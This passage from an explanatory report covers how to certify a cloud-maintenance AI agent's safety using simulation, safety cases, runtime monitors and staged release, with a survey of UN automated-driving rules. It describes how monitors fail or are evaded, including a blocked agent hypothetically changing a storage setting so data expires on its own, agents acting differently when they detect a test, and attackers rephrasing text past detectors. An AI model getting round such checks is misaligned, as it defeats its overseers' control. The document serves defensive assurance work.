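The 0.33% is lower than the 1.0% from the zero-failure formula because it is an average over all the sets of 300 runs that the developer might have collected, some of which happen to contain no long delays. To be 95% confident about the particular set they did collect, the developer has to use 1.0%.

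The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. This condition is weaker than independence, as Vincent and colleagues note, but a mix of simulated and real runs doesn't meet it. If the 300 old scores come from the simulator and the next one comes from a real server, we have no reason to assume that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among them. The condition also fails if the agent learns from its work or the storage service changes.

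*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* describes a robust version of conformal prediction that allows for a limited distance between simulated and real conditions. It has the same problem as the first method. If the total variation distance is 0.129, up to 12.9% of real runs could be unlike anything in the simulator, so no margin based on simulated runs can be guaranteed to hold in more than 87.1% of real runs.

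### Is real data the limit?

These results support the view that a lack of real-world data limits what anyone can certify more than a lack of computing power does. With 300 clean pairs, unlimited simulation lowers the sum of the two bounds only from 1.3% to 1.2%, while 3,000 clean real runs would give a bound of 0.1% without a simulator. Better simulators don't remove the limit by themselves, because showing that a simulator is better also takes real trials.

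The best reply is that useful real data can come from sources other than runs by the agent under test. The developer can learn how often each kind of task occurs from old request logs, and how long backups take from measurements of the storage service. Both can be collected before the agent exists and reused for every new version. Once the simulator reproduces them, the developer can use computing power to get evidence about a particular agent by running it in simulation. The reply is especially strong for software, where the test can use the same backup program as the company. If the test environment were an exact copy of the real one, each simulated run would be worth as much as a real run, and more computing would give a tighter bound.

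This works only to the extent that the developer can justify the word "exact". Bensalem and colleagues call for a rigorous argument that the gap between synthetic and real data has closed, and warn that a "photo-realistic" image is not necessarily real. A container can have the same backup program but lack the company's peak traffic, a colleague who changes a setting halfway through a task, or an outside service that fails in a new way. A new version of the agent may also use the storage service in ways that nobody has measured.

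The claim therefore holds for a simulator that the developer can judge only by its results, such as the learned world models in robotics. It is weaker for a software agent that is tested with its real tools. How much the limit matters also depends on how quickly the developer can collect real data. The company gives the cloud agent 3,000 tasks a month, so one month of supervised work without a violation would support the 0.1% bound directly. A carmaker would need 275 million miles of driving to show that its cars match the human death rate.

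## How does simulation evidence fit into a safety case?

Most developers cannot collect enough real-world data before a first release, so they have to combine simulated tests with other evidence. Engineers present this combined evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that regulators of automated vehicles receive a safety case. The document would describe the vehicle and its operation, analyse its safety, and provide test results and evidence of good safety management. It would also have to explain why the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

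### The cloud agent's safety case

The cloud agent's developer needs a claim that is precise enough to be wrong. For example, when version 4 of the agent handles maintenance requests from the company's own staff, it breaks one of its three rules in at most one task in 1,000. The 3,000 clean runs support this only if several other claims are also true:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
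|---|---|---|
| The three rules cover the harms that matter | A review of past accidents, and trial restorations of backups | A harmful action that breaks no rule |
| The scenarios match the company's work | A random draw from a year of requests | A new kind of request |
| The simulator responds as the real servers do | Real backup software, and 300 tasks repeated on real servers | A fault that the simulator lacks |
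| The oracle catches violations | 300 planted violations, all flagged | A kind of violation that nobody planted |
| The agent rarely breaks a rule in the simulator | 3,000 clean runs | A change to the model, instructions or tools |
| The agent behaves the same way in use | Paired runs with and without obvious signs of a test | A clue that nobody thought to vary |

A company that is 95% sure of each claim may be only 70% sure that all six are true, because six doubts of 5% can add up to 30%. For the test results, the 95% must come from a method such as conservative Bayesian inference, because a confidence level is not the probability that a claim is true. Three million more simulated runs would remove most of the doubt about the fifth claim, but would raise the company's confidence in all six only to about 75%. Restoring some backups or planting more violations would cost far less and might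 strengthen the case as much.

### Enforcing the rules during use

The developer can also put a runtime monitor between the agent and the servers. The monitor checks each command before it takes effect and blocks it if it would break a rule, whereas the oracle finds a violation after the run. For the backup rule, the monitor needs only three facts: which data the command would destroy, when that data last changed, and when the last complete backup finished. This makes the monitor simple enough for a formal proof, unlike the agent.

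The monitor changes what the developer has to test:

- **Attempts.** A blocked command destroys nothing, so a test that counts only lost data would give a careless agent a perfect record. The developer has to count the commands that the monitor blocked.
- **What the agent does next.** After a block, the agent might order a backup or ask for help. It might also change a storage setting so that the data expires by itself the next day.
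- **Wrongly blocked commands.** If the monitor often stops legitimate work, employees will look for ways around it.
- **Updates.** A new version of the agent resets its count of clean runs to zero, but a proof about the monitor still holds.

### Multiplying by the chance of a flaw

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how much such a component can add. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply their result to control systems that have to meet deadlines. One part of the system, channel A, does the whole job and is so complex that engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B does only the critical part and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The system fails only when both channels fail at once, and

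P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B has a flaw, the calculation uses the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. Multiplying is valid because whether B's design contains a flaw has no effect on whether A fails at its next task.

The cloud agent is channel A and the monitor is channel B. If the agent tries to break the backup rule in at most 0.1% of tasks, and the monitor has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, the probability of a violation is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

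Burns and Littlewood point out that engineers can't multiply two ordinary failure rates this way, because separately written programs often fail together, as they did in the coding-agent experiment described earlier.

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average of two cases: a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the agent never breaks the backup rule in use, and a 1% chance that the monitor has a flaw and the agent may break the rule as often as once in 1,000 tasks. The chance of any violation is therefore at most 1%, whether the agent does 10,000 tasks or 10 million. Without a monitor, the developer needed 3 million clean runs to support the same assurance for just 10,000 tasks. But if a violation occurs, the company should expect more, because it now knows that the monitor has a flaw.

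The calculation covers only the rule that the monitor enforces. For the other two rules, the bound remains 0.1%. The developer could quite easily extend the monitor to cover access rights by blocking every command that changes them. Limiting the agent to the servers named in the task is easy if the request form contains a list of servers, but hard if an employee writes "clean up the old ones".

### Where the 1% comes from

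The 1% is a judgement, because no number of tests can measure the probability that a program is perfect. Burns and Littlewood would base that judgement on a simple design, mathematical analysis and testing. They acknowledge that the analysis can be wrong, for example because of an error in the processor's manual. Similarly, the storage service's manual could leave out a command that deletes data.

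The doubts about the agent and the monitor may also be related. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone has misunderstood what the storage service means by a "complete" backup. If they have, the agent breaks the rule in 1% of tasks and the monitor has a 10% chance of containing a flaw; if they haven't, neither ever fails. The averages are still 0.1% and 1%, but the probability that both fail on a task is 10% × 1% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is ten times the product of the averages. The 3,000 clean runs wouldn't reveal the problem if the oracle relied on the same misunderstanding. Burns and Littlewood argue that for deadlines, engineers can often judge the two channels independently because the methods of analysis are so different. That argument is harder to make when the agent's oracle and its monitor read the same backup log.

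### When a perfect monitor isn't enough

A monitor can work as its designers intended and still fail to prevent harm, because it may not observe the relevant state. If the storage service reports a backup as finished before it has written the data, the log is wrong and the monitor allows the deletion. The state can also change between the check and the action, which a proof that ignores timing would not cover. For example, a customer might save a new record half a second after the monitor checks the log, and the delete command would then destroy the only copy.

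The envelope can also be incomplete. For example, the cloud agent's three rules allow it to shut down the payment server during a sale if the task names that server. Burns and Littlewood set aside the equivalent problem by assuming that the specified deadlines are right. If a deadline were too late for stable flight, an aircraft could be lost even though both channels met it.

Finally, blocking an action helps only if there is something safer to do instead. Refusing to delete data usually leaves the company no worse off, but if the disk is nearly full, the database may stop. A car on a motorway can't do nothing, and stopping in its lane may be dangerous. The developer has to test these fallback actions as carefully as the agent's normal work.

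### Monitors for language-model agents

For rules that are harder to check than a backup log, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to predict problems. It records each step the agent takes and uses past frequencies to estimate how likely each step is to follow another, updating as the agent works. A standard verification program then uses these estimates to calculate, for example, the agent's chance of finishing its task. If the result crosses a chosen threshold, the monitor can alert a person or stop the agent.

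Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard on an agent that repairs software bugs, where it could reveal that the agent was stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, with no measurements of how many failures it catches, and developers have to define the possible states by hand. It also seems better suited to common problems than to rare violations. For example, if the cloud agent has never deleted data straight after skipping a backup check, the estimated probability of that step will be zero if it is based only on observed frequencies.

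Other monitors have to enforce a rule without knowing all the facts, such as whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that checks each message separately and blocks anything above 50% would allow both. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

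The method calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the individual probabilities, however the events are correlated. This matters most when several safeguards protect the same thing. If two detectors each miss 1% of confidential files, assuming independence gives a 0.01% chance that both miss a given file, but the true figure could be as high as 1%.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and 50 yes-or-no facts have about a thousand trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the facts and how pairs of them vary together, which takes 1,275 quantities for 50 facts. If the inputs are correct, the bound is never too low, but it may be too high, so the monitor may block some safe actions. They report that their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods in tests on agents that use command lines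 and other tools.

The inputs come from tests of the detectors, using the Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier. They are the method's weakest point because Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume, without testing this, that attackers can't change how often a detector fails. An attacker who learns to phrase confidential text so that the detector misses it would make the calculated bound meaningless.

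### Three layers, and what they share

Bensalem and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, a first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects any plan that would disturb residents during rest periods. A second layer checks the current situation and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a third layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot when someone steps into the corridor.

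One could object that a single program running throughout the task would have all the same information. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the three stages, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a layer. Their practical advice to test and certify each check separately still makes sense.

If the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then without assuming independence

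P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers works 99.9% of the time, the agent is safe at least 99.7% of the time. The failure probabilities add up to 0.3% because each layer guards against its own kind of failure, so all three have to work. Littlewood and Rushby could multiply the failure probabilities in their two-channel system because either channel can prevent the failure.

Bensalem and colleagues worry that when one language model runs several layers, a single attack or hallucination could make them all fail together. If the three layers always fail together, the total is 0.1% instead of 0.3%, so their bound still holds but is too cautious. Shared failures are more dangerous when a developer relies on one layer to catch what another has missed, for example when a monitor uses the same model as the agent.

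They suggest that the last layer use a separate mathematical model of the robot's movement. They also suggest using different language models for different layers, but expect this to help less because the leading models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have begun to require safety cases for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU members, and they recognise each other's approvals. A parallel technical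 regulation gives other countries, including the United States and China, a template for their own laws.

A United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. UN News had expected the driverless vehicle rules to take effect within about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

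The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must have a safety management system that covers the product's whole life and that outsiders audit, and a safety case that an authority reviews. It must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it after release and report on its performance. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

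Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's requirement that test scenarios include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. The safety case must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" that the manufacturer used to decide whether it had covered enough conditions. Assessors judge whether the simulated, track and road tests together are sufficient, so evidence from one kind of test can fill a gap in another.

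None of these passages sets a numerical confidence level or a maximum crash rate. The manufacturer chooses its own targets and has to defend them. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". That goes too far, since the passages it quotes count road tests towards the total.

Simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, the criteria in the draft of the parallel regulation even covered the qualifications of the people who work with the tools. The Alliance considers this far too prescriptive, and complains that the draft still gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Project Bluebird's researchers also lack such a benchmark for their digital twin.

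### A careful human driver

Supporters of the rules say a common standard will spare manufacturers from dealing with different national laws and give the public more confidence. The carmakers' Alliance also backed adoption, despite its criticisms. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, was more reserved. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it welcomes the rules as a beginning but says the "true test" will come from operational experience.

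The carmakers and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) both objected that the draft didn't define how to measure the safety of a "competent and careful human driver". A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose and explain their own approach, without presuming that any approach is better than another. The guidance is still a draft, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

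The two groups want different remedies. The Alliance asks for objective measures and fewer rules about companies' internal processes. It also objects to the draft's statement that an automated vehicle "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system can meet an absolute requirement. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to assess each safety case. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports fears safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

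A fixed limit on deaths would be hard to enforce before release, because a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. This is a good reason to accept a broader argument instead of a single number. But a broader argument depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement, which strengthens the case for independent review.

Independent review matters for software agents too. The argument that an agent is safe because it can't do serious harm gets weaker with each more capable model. If a developer publishes only part of its evidence, outside readers can't tell whether the rest would change their conclusion, so reviewers need access to all of it.

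### Release as continued testing

A safety case that relies on simulation leaves doubts that only real use can settle. Developers can limit the harm by releasing an agent in stages and widening its use only if each stage goes well. The cloud agent's company might plan the following stages, where the last two columns assume that every earlier stage was clean and count only real tasks as evidence:

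| Stage | Tasks | Highest violation rate not ruled out at the start | Violations that this rate would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves every change | 300 | No bound yet | The engineer should stop them |
| Servers without customer data | 600 | 1.0% | 6 |
| A share of the remaining servers | 2,100 | 0.33% | 7 |
| Full use | 3,000 a month | 0.10% | 3 a month |

Although the bound gets tighter between the second and third stages, the possible number of violations rises slightly because the company gives the agent more work. Smaller steps would reduce the risk at each stage but delay full use. A bound from one stage applies to the next only if every stage contains the same mix of tasks. Companies usually start with the easiest work, and 900 tasks without a violation on unimportant servers are little evidence of how the agent will behave on the customer database.

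Releasing in stages gives the company a chance to stop a bad agent early, though it doesn't make the agent any less likely to break a rule in a given task. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks will first do so after about 100 tasks on average, when most of the company's servers are still out of its reach. Staging works only if someone notices the violation, so the oracle has to keep checking the logs after release. Spreading a stage over several weeks also helps, because a trial that lasts an afternoon could miss faults that affect every task on one unusual day.

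The runtime monitor makes this continued testing safer, because each command it blocks gives the company evidence about the agent without any loss of data. If it correctly blocks a forbidden delete command in two of the first 3,000 real tasks, the upper bound on the agent's rate of attempts is 0.21%. With a 1% chance of a flaw in the monitor, the violation probability for the backup rule is at most about one in 48,000. The company can update this figure every month without waiting for an accident.

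Any such count needs a denominator. Consumer Reports asks companies to report how many miles their automated cars drive as well as how many crashes they have, because crash counts alone can't show whether a car is safe. It also wants crash reports to state whether a remote operator was helping the car and whether the car was outside the conditions it was designed for. The carmakers' Alliance worries about reports of trivial events, arguing that a threshold based on "medical attention" could cover a crash after which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

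Staged release also exposes people to a risk the developer has not yet measured. The cloud company can reduce the harm by backing up its data and starting with servers it can easily restore. A carmaker can start at low speeds and in good weather, but it can't undo a crash, and the pedestrians around the car never agreed to be part of the test.
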